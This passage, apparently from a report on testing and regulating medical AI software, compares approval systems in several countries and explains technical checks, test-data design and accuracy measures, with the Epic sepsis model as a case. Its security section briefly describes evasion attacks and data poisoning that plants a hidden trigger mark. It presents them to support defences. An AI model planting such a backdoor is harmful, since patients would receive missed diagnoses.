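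China has also written unusually detailed technical standards for testing AI devices. The RAPS textbook, which dates from 2022 or earlier, lists standards on terminology, data sets, data labelling and test methods for particular products, including software that finds lung nodules on CT scans or analyses photographs of the retina. Some were in force at the time, and others were still proposals or drafts. Such standards are generally voluntary, but a developer that ignores them has to persuade the reviewer that its own method is as good.

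In China, a developer can avoid a clinical trial if the product is on an official exemption list, or if the developer can show that it is equivalent to a product already registered there. A class III program with no such equivalent generally needs a trial, usually in several hospitals.

### Russia

Russian law requires developers to complete separate technical and clinical tests before registration. A testing laboratory first checks the software against its documentation and the relevant standards, and an authorised medical institution then carries out the clinical tests. An expert institute examines the file before the federal health regulator, Roszdravnadzor, decides whether to register the software. Clinical tests of diagnostic software generally use existing patient data. The law reserves tests with human participants mainly for new types of device and riskier procedures.

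In 2019 Sergey Morozov and colleagues at Moscow's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine tried to make the clinical step more precise by publishing a method for the clinical testing and acceptance of AI radiology software. They treat clinical tests as preparation for registration and propose ways of evaluating a program's accuracy and efficiency. Acceptance is a separate decision by a health service about whether the software works well enough for its own use. Moscow applied this idea on a large scale from 2020, when it began connecting different companies' AI products to its shared radiology network and testing each one before it could process patients' images. A nationally registered program could therefore still fail to get into Moscow's hospitals.

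### Japan and South Korea

In Japan the health minister approves higher-risk devices after a review by the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, a public body. Private bodies can certify lower-risk products for which the ministry has published a standard, and software that poses almost no risk falls outside the device law. The developer has to show quality, efficacy and safety, and needs a clinical trial if other evidence cannot establish efficacy and safety. Other evidence is often enough for diagnostic software. The ministry made clear in 2021 that a performance test on existing medical images, with no extra procedure for the patient, does not count as a clinical trial, so it is exempt from the rules for one. Japan also has a staged approval scheme for software.

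In South Korea, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approves devices in the two highest of four risk classes, while a public institute under it certifies class II products. The ministry issued guidance on AI devices in 2017, earlier than most regulators, and let developers show clinical effectiveness with patient data that hospitals had already collected. A separate law on digital medical products took effect in January 2025, so software no longer has to fit rules written for physical equipment. The developer arranges the tests, and new clinical trials take place in hospitals designated by the ministry. A trial is most likely to be needed when the product has a new purpose or works in a way that no approved device does.

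### The seven systems compared

| Place | What the developer must show | Who runs the test | Who reviews it | When patient data are compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Equivalence to a predicate (510(k)), or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness (De Novo, premarket approval) | Developer | FDA | New study nearly always for premarket approval; otherwise case by case |
| European Union | Safety and performance requirements; AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 | Developer | Notified body; nobody outside the company for class I | Clinical evaluation for all classes; new study normally for class III |
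| Great Britain | Essential requirements of the 2002 regulations | Developer | Approved body; nobody outside the company for class I | Clinical evaluation for all classes; new study for class III unless existing data suffice |
| China | Safety and effectiveness | Laboratory or developer, then hospitals for any trial | National regulator (class III) or provincial regulator (class II) | Trial generally for class III without an exemption or equivalent |
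| Russia | Safety, quality and effectiveness | Laboratory, then medical institution | Roszdravnadzor, with an expert institute | Clinical tests before registration, generally on existing data for software |
| Japan | Quality, efficacy and safety | Developer | Public agency, or a certification body for some lower-risk products | Trial if other evidence is insufficient |
| South Korea | Safety and effectiveness | Developer, with designated hospitals for trials | Ministry, or a public institute for class II | Case by case; existing data often suffice |

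## What does the technical part of the test cover?

The technical part checks the software's engineering, mostly before anyone measures how well it finds disease in patients. The most detailed public instructions are in two non-binding FDA documents: a final guidance from June 2023 on medical device software in general, and the 2025 draft on AI, which adds checks specific to trained models. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

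### Freezing the version

The version number the company freezes has to cover the code, the threshold, the model's learned settings, and the step that resizes and brightens each X-ray before the model processes it.

Some models give exactly the expected results only on certain combinations of hardware and software, according to the *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. For example, one graphics card may round numbers more coarsely than another, so an X-ray that scores 50.1 on the company's computer could score 49.9 on the hospital's and no longer be flagged if the cutoff is 50.

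The FDA asks for a version history, a table that gives the date of each tested version and what changed since the one before. The last row is the version for sale. The company meets the requirement if it tested that version, or if it lists every difference between that version and the tested one and shows that none affects safety or effectiveness. In clinical studies, the FDA also wants a record of which version processed each patient's data. The record shows whether the software changed during the study. For example, if an engineer makes a small repair halfway through a study of 600 patients, the first 300 and the last 300 are tested with different versions.

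### Checking each requirement

Next, the company writes down everything the software must do and tests each item. The FDA calls this list the software requirements specification. Each requirement should have at least one test, and each known hazard should lead to a requirement that controls it, so that a reviewer can trace a danger to the test that deals with it. For the collapsed-lung program, part of the list might look like this:

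| Hazard | Requirement | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| An X-ray disappears from the queue | Every X-ray stays in the queue until a radiologist has read it | Send 1,000 X-rays, including 50 damaged files | All 1,000 are still in the queue |
| The flag goes to the wrong patient | Each flag carries the examination number from the image file | Send X-rays of two patients with the same name at the same moment | Each flag matches its own file |
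| The network fails and a flag is lost | The program resends unsent flags when the connection returns | Disconnect the network for ten minutes | Every flag arrives, and none arrives twice |
| The program applies the threshold wrongly | A score of 50 produces a flag and a score of 49 does not | Feed in scores of 49, 50 and 51 | Only the last two produce flags |

The first two or three rows matter most for triage software. Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* (2025) advises developers to show that such software never removes a case from the queue and that its alerts are reliable and prompt.

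Engineers usually test at three levels. A unit test checks one small piece of code, such as the code that compares a score with 50. An integration test checks that the pieces work together, and a system test follows an X-ray from the machine to a flag on the radiologist's screen. At each level, the company writes down the expected result first, and the program passes if the actual result matches it. After any change, the company does regression testing, which means rerunning tests the program passed before, because a repair in one place can break something elsewhere.

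The FDA asks for more test documentation when the risk is higher. If a fault could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury, the developer submits the full protocols and reports for the unit, integration and system tests. Otherwise, it can summarise the unit and integration tests and submit only the system test in full.

These tests are good at finding mistakes in ordinary code but much weaker at finding them in the model itself. Ordinary code has branches, and testers can try to run each one. A neural network runs the same calculations on every image, so a single X-ray may run all of its code while leaving much of what it has learned unused. ITU cites a case in which tests ran every statement in the code but activated only 34% of the network's neurons, the small units that do its calculations.

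### Setting limits on the input

The company must also state which images the program can accept. The FDA asks for a list of compatible machines, or a specification they must meet, and the acceptable ways of taking the image. For the collapsed-lung program, the list would name the makes of X-ray machine, the frontal views and a minimum resolution. The company then sends the program files from every listed machine, along with some just inside and just outside each limit. The program passes if it processes the acceptable files correctly and reports the others as unreadable, leaving them at their normal place in the queue.

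Some of the faults this catches are simple. X-ray files can store bone as either high or low numbers, and a label in the file records which. If the program ignores the label, it will analyse some X-rays with light and dark reversed. Missing values cause similar trouble in software that uses blood tests or vital signs. If a hospital's system records a missing result as zero, the software may treat it as a dangerously low reading. The same field can also mean different things in different places. The FDA points out that one organisation may use "sex" for sex at birth and another for the sex that patients report themselves.

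Image quality is harder to handle because a program that refuses poor images, such as blurred X-rays, can raise its measured accuracy by leaving out difficult cases. The FDA therefore advises developers to report how many cases the quality check removed and to recalculate the results as if the model had got all of them wrong.

Suppose the test set contains 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the quality check rejects 20 of them. The program flags 171 of the remaining 180, so its sensitivity appears to be 171/180, or 95%. If the 20 rejected cases count as misses, the sensitivity is 171/200, or 85.5%. If the rejected X-rays are harder than the rest, the program's sensitivity on all 200 would lie between the two figures, so a hospital should know both.

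### Repeating the same measurement

A program should give the same X-ray the same score every time. The accidental random shifts described earlier, which moved one X-ray from 47 to 53, would fail this check immediately. Repeating one file is cheap, and for most image-reading models the company can simply require identical scores. (Generative models, which may word their answer differently on each run, need another approach.)

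A stricter version measures the same patient more than once. The FDA distinguishes repeatability (agreement under the same conditions) from reproducibility (agreement under different conditions, such as another operator or machine). The usual summary is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how far they typically fall from their average. The company passes if the standard deviation is below a limit it set in advance.

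Variation matters mainly near the threshold. If a patient's scores average 51 with a standard deviation of 2 and follow a bell curve, about 31% of that patient's X-rays will score below 50 and get no flag. With a standard deviation of 1, the share falls to about 16%. A patient whose scores average 60 would almost always be flagged in either case.

Repeatedly X-raying patients just to test software would be wrong because of the radiation, and the FDA accepts that some devices cannot have such a study for this reason. A developer can instead use simulated images or a phantom, which is an object that imitates part of the body. Neither needs a reference standard, because the test measures only whether the scores agree with one another, so a model that gave every X-ray the same score would pass.

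### Making small changes

Robustness testing checks whether the result stays the same when the image changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The company might take 500 X-rays, rotate each by two degrees, add a little grainy noise, or change the brightness, then count how many results cross the threshold. It could also process the same raw image with the sharper or softer settings that different manufacturers use. The equivalent for CT is to vary the reconstruction, the calculation that turns the scanner's measurements into pictures.

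Before testing, the company needs to set two limits: how large a change the program must tolerate, and how many results may switch. If a rotation of two degrees moves 40 of the 500 X-rays across the threshold, the program is probably relying on something other than the collapsed lung. Technicians rarely position patients that precisely, so rotations of this size are common in practice. The FDA asks developers to test the changes they can reasonably foresee, and to test more where the risk is greater.

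Testers call this metamorphic testing. It is useful because they don't need to know the right answer for each altered image, only that it should be the same as before. But they must choose the alterations carefully. Strong noise can hide the thin line of a small lung collapse, and cropping the top of the picture can remove it altogether. A program that stops flagging such an X-ray hasn't made an error, because the image no longer shows the collapse.

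Artificial changes to images also cover only the differences that engineers think of. ITU warns that models often learn from data from one place and one kind of equipment, and can pick up properties specific to that equipment. A new machine may differ in several ways at once, so the company still needs to include real images from each listed make when it chooses test cases.

### Inputs outside the intended use

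The model will produce a score for any picture, even an X-ray of a foot. So the company tests the program with images it was never meant to handle, including side views of the chest, X-rays of abdomens and children, and perhaps a scanned letter that someone filed as an X-ray. The program passes if it declines to give a result, records why, and leaves the image alone.

The software can use labels in the file to catch many unsuitable X-rays, but not when a technician has chosen the wrong label. A second check on the picture itself can detect a foot. If the date of birth is missing, that check is much less likely to detect that a patient is 16, because the chest may look like an adult's. The company can refuse every X-ray without an age, which will leave some adults unsorted, or accept them all and warn the user. Either choice can be reasonable if the company tests and explains it. The FDA expects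 the risk assessment to cover foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, so the company cannot dismiss such cases by pointing to the manual.

### Security

Attackers can get into a hospital network through a program connected to it. The FDA asks for at least two security tests of AI devices. In fuzz testing, an automated tool sends the program large numbers of malformed files to see whether any make it crash or malfunction. In penetration testing, specialists try to break in as an attacker would. The company passes if the faults found are repaired or pose an acceptably small risk, and if an attack leaves the X-ray queue intact.

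Trained models have some risks that ordinary software doesn't. One is evasion, in which someone alters an image slightly so that the model misreads it, though a radiologist might not notice the change. Developers can make the model more resistant by training it on altered images, but the FDA notes that this may reduce accuracy on normal ones. It wants developers to explain how they balanced resistance and accuracy.

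Another attack is data poisoning, in which someone slips false examples into the training data. This is hard to detect by testing the finished model. If the false examples teach the model to miss collapsed lungs only when a particular mark appears in the corner of the image, it will do well on any test set without the mark. The main protection comes earlier, when the company collects the data. The company can check where each file came from, look for unusual cases, and store a digital fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file.

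### Passing the checks and being wrong

A program can pass all of these checks and still be clinically wrong, because the checks compare the software with its specification. The specification can require a flag at a score of 50, but it can't define which X-rays should get that score, because the model learned how to score them from examples.

If most of the collapsed lungs in the training data came from portable machines, which staff wheel to the beds of very ill patients, the model might learn to give high scores to portable X-rays. Its scores would be repeatable and would hold up under noise and rotation, because the images would still look like portable X-rays. Its flags would appear promptly beside the right names. But the program would often flag portable X-rays of normal lungs and miss collapsed lungs on other X-rays. Only a comparison with a reference standard would reveal this, and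 the test cases would have to include both of those kinds of X-ray.

Software can also fail a requirement without harming patients. The program might take 45 seconds to send a flag when the specification allows 30, but this makes no difference to patients in a hospital where X-rays wait an hour to be read. The FDA allows developers to release software with known defects, provided they list each one, assess its effect on safety and effectiveness, and justify leaving it unrepaired. That assessment depends on how well the company knows how hospitals use the program. A 15-second delay that is harmless in a reading queue might be harmful in software that controls a ventilator.

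### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

An accurate model can also fail under ordinary working conditions. The best-known example, now several years old, is a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. In an earlier comparison on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade, it did at least as well as human graders.

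Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied the system's use in 11 Thai clinics. They visited regularly over eight months to observe and interview nurses, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in badly lit rooms. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

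The designers intended these rejections, which probably prevented some wrong answers but also greatly reduced the benefit to the clinics. A system that is right about 95% of the images it accepts, but rejects a fifth of them, gives a correct answer for only 76% of all images.

Later work was more encouraging about accuracy. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review, describes a prospective study, which tested patients as they came in, at several Thai sites. The system matched retina specialists and gave results during the visit, but it still rejected between 8% and 39% of images. Poor lighting, weak connections and disrupted routines remained problems. With a range that wide, a clinic cannot tell from the published accuracy how many of its own patients would go home without a result. The developer could find out by trying the camera and the quality limit in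 a few ordinary clinics, with their existing rooms and lighting, before fixing the specification.

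## What should the test data look like?

Once the software passes its technical checks, the company has to measure how accurate the software is on patients' cases. The choice of cases can change the result as much as a better model would. The most detailed American advice is in the data-management part of the FDA's 2025 draft guidance. Internationally, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten short principles, four of which directly concern test data. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, report that the ten principles are practically identical to a list that the American, British and Canadian regulators published in 2021. The principles are not binding, but regulators have agreed on the outline for some years.

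### Separating the test from the training

The test X-rays should come from patients who have no X-rays in the training data. A patient with a collapsed lung usually has several X-rays: one on arrival, one after the doctors insert a chest drain, and more while the lung expands. Suppose the company puts a random tenth of its X-rays in the test set and the rest in the training data. If a patient has five X-rays and one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data is 99.99%.

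If X-rays from the same patient appear in both the training and test data, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease. For example, a patient's five X-rays may all show the same healed rib fracture, pacemaker and curve of the spine. If the model learned during training that a chest with these features has a collapsed lung, it can give the right answer for the test X-ray without finding any air around the lung. Engineers call this leakage, because information from the training data has reached the test.

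Suppose 100 of the 200 collapsed lungs in the test belong to patients who also appear in the training data. The program flags 98 of those 100, but only 84 of the 100 from new patients. The company would report a sensitivity of 182/200, or 91%. But nearly every patient in a hospital that buys the program will be new to it, so 84% is the better estimate.

The company can prevent this by putting all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data. The model may still rely on clues specific to a hospital. If a hospital with a chest surgery unit supplied most of the X-rays showing collapsed lungs, the model may learn to recognise that hospital's X-rays by the style of the letters its technicians place at the edge of the picture. X-rays of new patients from the same hospital would have the same letters, so testing on them would miss the problem, as with the rulers in the melanoma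 photographs. Test cases from other hospitals would expose it.

IMDRF asks developers to consider every way the training and test sets could depend on each other, including shared patients, sites and data collection methods. It also says that the amount of testing at outside hospitals should be in proportion to the product's risk.

Sometimes an outside hospital is the wrong place to test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software is made by Epic, an American maker of electronic health records, and each hospital group trains its own copy of the current version on its own records. A test elsewhere would have measured a different model, so the researchers separated the data by time instead, training the model on about 250,000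 hospital visits from the first five months of 2023 and testing it on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024.

### Patients, machines and hospitals like the real ones

An independent test can still mislead if its patients differ from those the product will be used on. The FDA asks developers to describe the test patients' disease severity, other conditions, age, sex, race and ethnicity, as well as the machines used and the collection sites. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, preferably a mixture such as a large teaching hospital and a community hospital.

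Non-medical differences between places can also affect how well software works. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* describes software that searched health records for lung cancer patients with certain tumour mutations. It worked well in Washington state but significantly less well in Kentucky, where the records used different terms for types of cancer. Pew also cites a 2020 analysis of 74 studies behind image-reading AI. Most relied on data from only California, New York and Massachusetts, and 34 states contributed no data.

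Severity can change the result just as much. Suppose that, at a fixed threshold, the collapsed-lung program flags 98% of large collapses and 70% of small ones. Its sensitivity is 92.4% in a test set where 80% of the collapses are large, but 84% in an emergency department where half of them are.

Developers who test on foreign patients have to explain to the FDA how those patients and their medical care compare with patients and care in the US. The agency may also want a higher proportion of US data for AI than for other devices, because a model can learn patterns peculiar to its data and users cannot easily detect this.

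An overall figure can also hide a group of patients for whom the program works poorly. If the 200 collapsed lungs include 10 from patients over 85, and the program misses 5 of those but only 10 of the other 190, its sensitivity is 92.5% overall but 50% in patients over 85. With only 10 cases, the company cannot tell whether that gap is a real weakness or chance. It needs enough cases in each subgroup that matters to measure sensitivity as precisely as it wants. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that, of 505 devices with a reported clinical study, 29% had published results by sex and 23% by age.

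Some archives do not record the relevant details. The FDA accepts this if the developer explains why the data are still suitable. It is stricter about data cleaning. Developers may remove incomplete or incorrect records from the training data, since that can produce a better model, but they may process the test data only in ways that match what the product will do in use. For example, if one in ten blood test results is missing in real hospitals, one in ten should be missing from the test data.

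### Adding diseased and difficult cases

About 2% of the emergency X-rays in the running example show a collapsed lung. To get 200 such X-rays from consecutive patients, the company would need 10,000 X-rays, and a panel of three radiologists would make 30,000 readings. If the company instead searches an archive for 200 X-rays with a collapsed lung and adds 400 without one, the panel makes 1,800 readings. Deliberately adding diseased or difficult cases is called enrichment, and it is common. For example, about a third of Qure.ai's test X-rays showed a collapsed lung.

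Enrichment greatly raises the share of flags that are correct, but it does not by itself change sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only among patients with the condition and specificity only among patients without it. But the way the company finds the extra cases can distort both figures. If it searches old reports for "collapsed lung", it finds the collapses that a radiologist noticed. The faint ones that everybody missed are filed as normal, so the test does not measure whether the program can find them.

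The cases without the disease need to be chosen with the same care. Suppose the program correctly ignores 95% of ordinary chests but only 60% of those with a feature that resembles a collapsed lung, such as a fold of skin or a large air pocket from emphysema. If a fifth of the emergency department patients without the disease have such a feature, the program's specificity there is 88%. A company that tested only ordinary chests would report 95%, and one that made half its cases look-alikes to be thorough would report 77.5%. The company can avoid both errors by recording why it chose each case, reporting results separately for ordinary and difficult cases, and then combining them in the proportions that hospitals see.

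AUC also depends on the mix of patients, though in principle it does not depend on how common the disease is. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.89 for the sepsis software across all visits, but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and most were probably easy to score as low-risk. A developer could raise the AUC further by adding more of them to the test data, without improving the software for the sicker patients doctors need help with.

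### Deciding the truth without seeing the output

The people who set the reference standard must not know what the software concluded. Suppose a panel of radiologists is unsure whether a faint line on an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. If they can see that the software flagged the X-ray, they may decide that it does, and if they see no flag, they may decide that it doesn't. If they settle 20 doubtful X-rays this way, the software will be scored as correct on all 20, even though these are the cases where it was most likely to be wrong.

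The FDA also wants the person using the software not to know the true answer. It recommends that each specialist judge the cases without knowing the others' decisions, because a senior radiologist who speaks first can sway the rest.

Doctors cannot always review every record. When Bayesian Health, an American company, tested its sepsis software, computer rules first identified hospital stays without signs of both infection and the organ damage that sepsis causes. Doctors judged the remaining stays without knowing what the rules had concluded. According to the FDA's public summary, doctors also reviewed a portion of the stays classed as clearly free of sepsis, to check that the rules had not missed cases.

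Masking becomes much harder once a product is in use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the current Epic software at four US health systems while staff were receiving its alerts. The study identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt a doctor to place the orders that later made the alert count as correct. The rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier rates at every site, which suggests this effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent test, in which the software scored patients but no clinician saw the scores.

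### When specialists disagree

Competent radiologists can disagree about whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, so the labels used to test a program may contain errors, which can distort its measured accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays really show a collapse, and a panel of three radiologists misses 10 of them and wrongly sees a collapse in 18 of the other 900. The panel labels 108 X-rays as showing a collapse, and 90 of those labels are correct. Measured against these labels, a program that copied all of the panel's mistakes would score 100%, while a perfect program would have a sensitivity of 83% (90/108), and 10 of its correct flags would count as false alarms.

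That second program is a realistic possibility, because if the same radiologists labelled the training data, the model may have learned their habits, including the wrong ones. The company can reduce the problem by using a better reference standard, such as a CT scan, at least for the doubtful cases. Where no better standard exists, the figure measures agreement with specialists. This is probably why Bayesian Health's summary gives "positive percent agreement" with the doctors instead of sensitivity.

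The company also has to decide how to handle split votes, and the choice affects the program's measured agreement with the panel. Suppose the panel is unanimous on 170 of 200 X-rays, and the program agrees with it on 165 of these. On the 30 split cases, the program agrees with the majority 18 times. Its agreement is 183/200, or 91.5%, if the company keeps the split cases and 165/170, or 97%, if it drops them. The FDA asks developers how they handled uncertain cases and whether the amount of disagreement is normal for the task.

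For some diseases, specialists disagree about the definition as well as about individual patients. Dutta and colleagues scored the same software on the same 198,494 visits against three established definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on the quality of US hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
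| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health monitoring | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A developer could truthfully advertise any of the three AUCs. The only fair way to compare two sepsis products is to test both against the same definition of sepsis, preferably on the same patients.

### Keeping a record of every excluded case

Developers almost always leave out some of the cases they collect. If they don't list them, nobody can tell whether they removed unsuitable cases or awkward ones. Suppose the collapsed-lung company collects 1,200 X-rays and tests its program on 960. Its record might look like this:

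| Reason for removal | X-rays | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Another X-ray of a patient already in the test | 90 | Fix the rule in advance, for example by keeping each patient's first X-ray |
| Patient under 18 | 60 | Nothing more, because children are outside the intended use |
| Program rejected the image as too poor | 50 | Recalculate with these cases as errors |
| Panel could not reach a decision | 40 | Report how the program scored them |

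The most dangerous exclusions are those decided on after seeing the results. An engineer may notice that the program missed a collapsed lung because the patient's arm lay across the chest, and propose removing that X-ray as badly taken. If the engineer looks only at the failures, X-rays with the same fault that the program read correctly stay in the test, which makes the program look more accurate than it is. The FDA therefore wants the protocol to cover how cases are selected and prepared, even when the images come from an archive.

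Sensible exclusion rules set in advance can also change results substantially. In the four-site sepsis study, the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores vary a great deal. They therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at another. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the sites at a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the share caught falls to about 54% at the first system and 42% at the second. The exclusion is defensible because there is little left to predict when a patient arrives with sepsis. But a hospital needs the figures with and without the excluded patients to know how many of its sepsis patients the software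 will help.

### Using the same test again

A company that improves its program will want to test each new version, and the cheapest way is to reuse the old test set. But each reuse gives the company another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the set has 200 cases of collapsed lung, the program must flag at least 186 of them (93%) to pass, and it would flag 90% in the long run. It then has about a 9% chance of passing. If the company tests ten different versions that are all equally good, the chance that at least one of them passes is more than 60%.

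That calculation assumes that the versions make unrelated mistakes. Successive versions usually share most of their mistakes, which reduces the effect of luck. But engineers who see which X-rays the program missed will try to fix those errors, so the score on the old set tends to rise faster than accuracy on new patients. After a few rounds, the test set has in effect been used for training, even if no test image entered the training data.

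The FDA asks developers to justify any repeated test. An outside body can hold the images, as in China's national test sets, so that engineers cannot study the failures. It can also return only a pass or a fail and count the attempts. The count matters because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, even when the images are hidden.

The best remedy is to test each version on new cases, but specialists have to judge every case. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old set to check that a new version has not become worse at anything, and to base the published claim on a smaller set of new cases.

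### Synthetic cases

Synthetic data are computer-generated data made to resemble data from real patients. The FDA does not forbid them, but it asks developers to explain fully how they generated the data and why the data suit the purpose.

A major advantage of synthetic test images is that the developer knows what they show. For example, the company can insert a strip of air 5 millimetres wide into a normal chest X-ray, then make it narrower until the program stops flagging it, without needing a panel to decide whether the air is there. The same method can supply examples of rare conditions that few hospitals have in their archives.

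The main weakness of synthetic test images is that the program generating them can only produce variations on the images it was trained on. If it learned from the company's training X-rays, the test images will closely resemble the training data, which is another kind of leakage. If its examples never included a collapsed lung in a patient with severe scoliosis, it will probably not draw one correctly. A synthetic test set may therefore lack the unexpected cases that a test should reveal.

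Bayesian Health's submission shows one use of altered data that the FDA has accepted. The company changed some of the values that go into its software and deleted others to see how errors and gaps in hospital records would affect the results. The FDA's summary lists this work as non-clinical testing, and its evidence of the software's accuracy on patients comes from 7,732 real hospital visits. A developer who wanted to use simulated patients to support the main accuracy claim would probably face much harder questions, and could ask the FDA about the plan in advance.

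### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a well-known case of test data that made a product look better than it was. The model gave each hospital patient a new score every 15 minutes, and by 2021 hundreds of US hospitals had installed it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

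Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

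In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for agreeing with doctors who already suspected sepsis, and cases the doctors missed did not count against it. It also used antibiotics as an input. This is leakage through time, in which the model's inputs contain the answer before it makes its prediction. The Michigan team left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later evaluation on 77,000 adults that pointed to the same problem.

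According to Pew, Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had overlooked two published studies. Singh agreed that the dispute was about definitions and said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But a hospital buys such software to learn about sepsis before its doctors notice it, and Epic's definition could not test that. Results also varied between hospitals, with AUCs in outside tests ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

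None of this came to light before sale, because the model did not need FDA review. In 2022 the agency included sepsis-prediction software among the decision-support tools it would regulate as devices. Prenosis, a Chicago company, obtained the first authorisation for such a tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route in 2024. MedTech Dive noted at the time that hospitals were already using other sepsis tools that the FDA had not reviewed. The FDA loosened its decision-support guidance in January 2026 but still treats sepsis alerts as device functions, according to a summary by the CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation.

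Epic released the second version of its model in 2022, with local training and a different method. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. This time the outside results broadly supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The threshold needed to catch 60% of the sepsis cases left in the analysis still varied between systems. It was 14 at one and 37 at another, and between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

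The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's software on 30 April 2026, with the ImmunoScore as its predicate. Epic's first model had not gone through this review. Bayesian Health had aimed for the lower end of the margin of error to be above 80%, both for agreement on patients with sepsis and for agreement on those without it. The software flagged 185 of the 233 visits with sepsis (79.4%) at about the right time, so it missed the goal for patients with sepsis but met the one for patients without it. The FDA cleared it anyway based on all the evidence, including how often individual flags were correct. Hospitals can read about the missed goal in the public summary, whereas the Michigan researchers could find only limited public information about the performance of Epic's first model when they began their study.

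## Which measures are used, and how good is good enough?

A developer with good test cases must still decide what to measure and what result counts as a pass. The right measure depends on the software's output. Sensitivity suits a program that flags X-rays, but it does not show whether a program that outlines tumours puts the outline in the right place.

### Yes-or-no findings

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC are the usual measures for software that answers yes or no. None of them measures how often a positive result is correct. That figure, the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common the disease is.

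Suppose the collapsed-lung company has improved its model since the test of 100 X-rays, raising specificity from 85% to 90% while sensitivity stays at 90%. In a test set where half the X-rays show a collapsed lung, 90% of the program's flags are right. But in an emergency department, only about 200 of every 10,000 X-rays show one. The program flags 180 of those and 980 of the other 9,800, so only 180 of its 1,160 flags, or 16%, are right. A radiologist who expects 90% may decide within a week that the program is broken and stop looking at its flags. The company should therefore report the percentage of flags that would be right if collapsed lungs were as common as they are in the hospitals that will use the program.

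Some researchers call AUC misleading for rare diseases because it does not reveal this problem. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, arguing that AUC measures separation as intended, whether a disease is rare or common. But because AUC does not account for how much harm each kind of error does, they also hold that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

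### Marks on an image

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small tumour in the right lung, and the software flags the X-ray because it has mistaken a rib shadow in the left lung for a tumour. This is a success if the developer scores each X-ray as a whole, but one missed tumour and one false mark if the developer scores each location.

For software that marks suspicious areas, the FDA's 2022 guidance on detection aids suggests measures that take location into account. One is the free-response curve, which plots the share of lesions found against the number of false marks per image or set of images. For example, a program might find 80% of lung nodules with an average of one false mark per two X-rays, and 90% with an average of two per X-ray.

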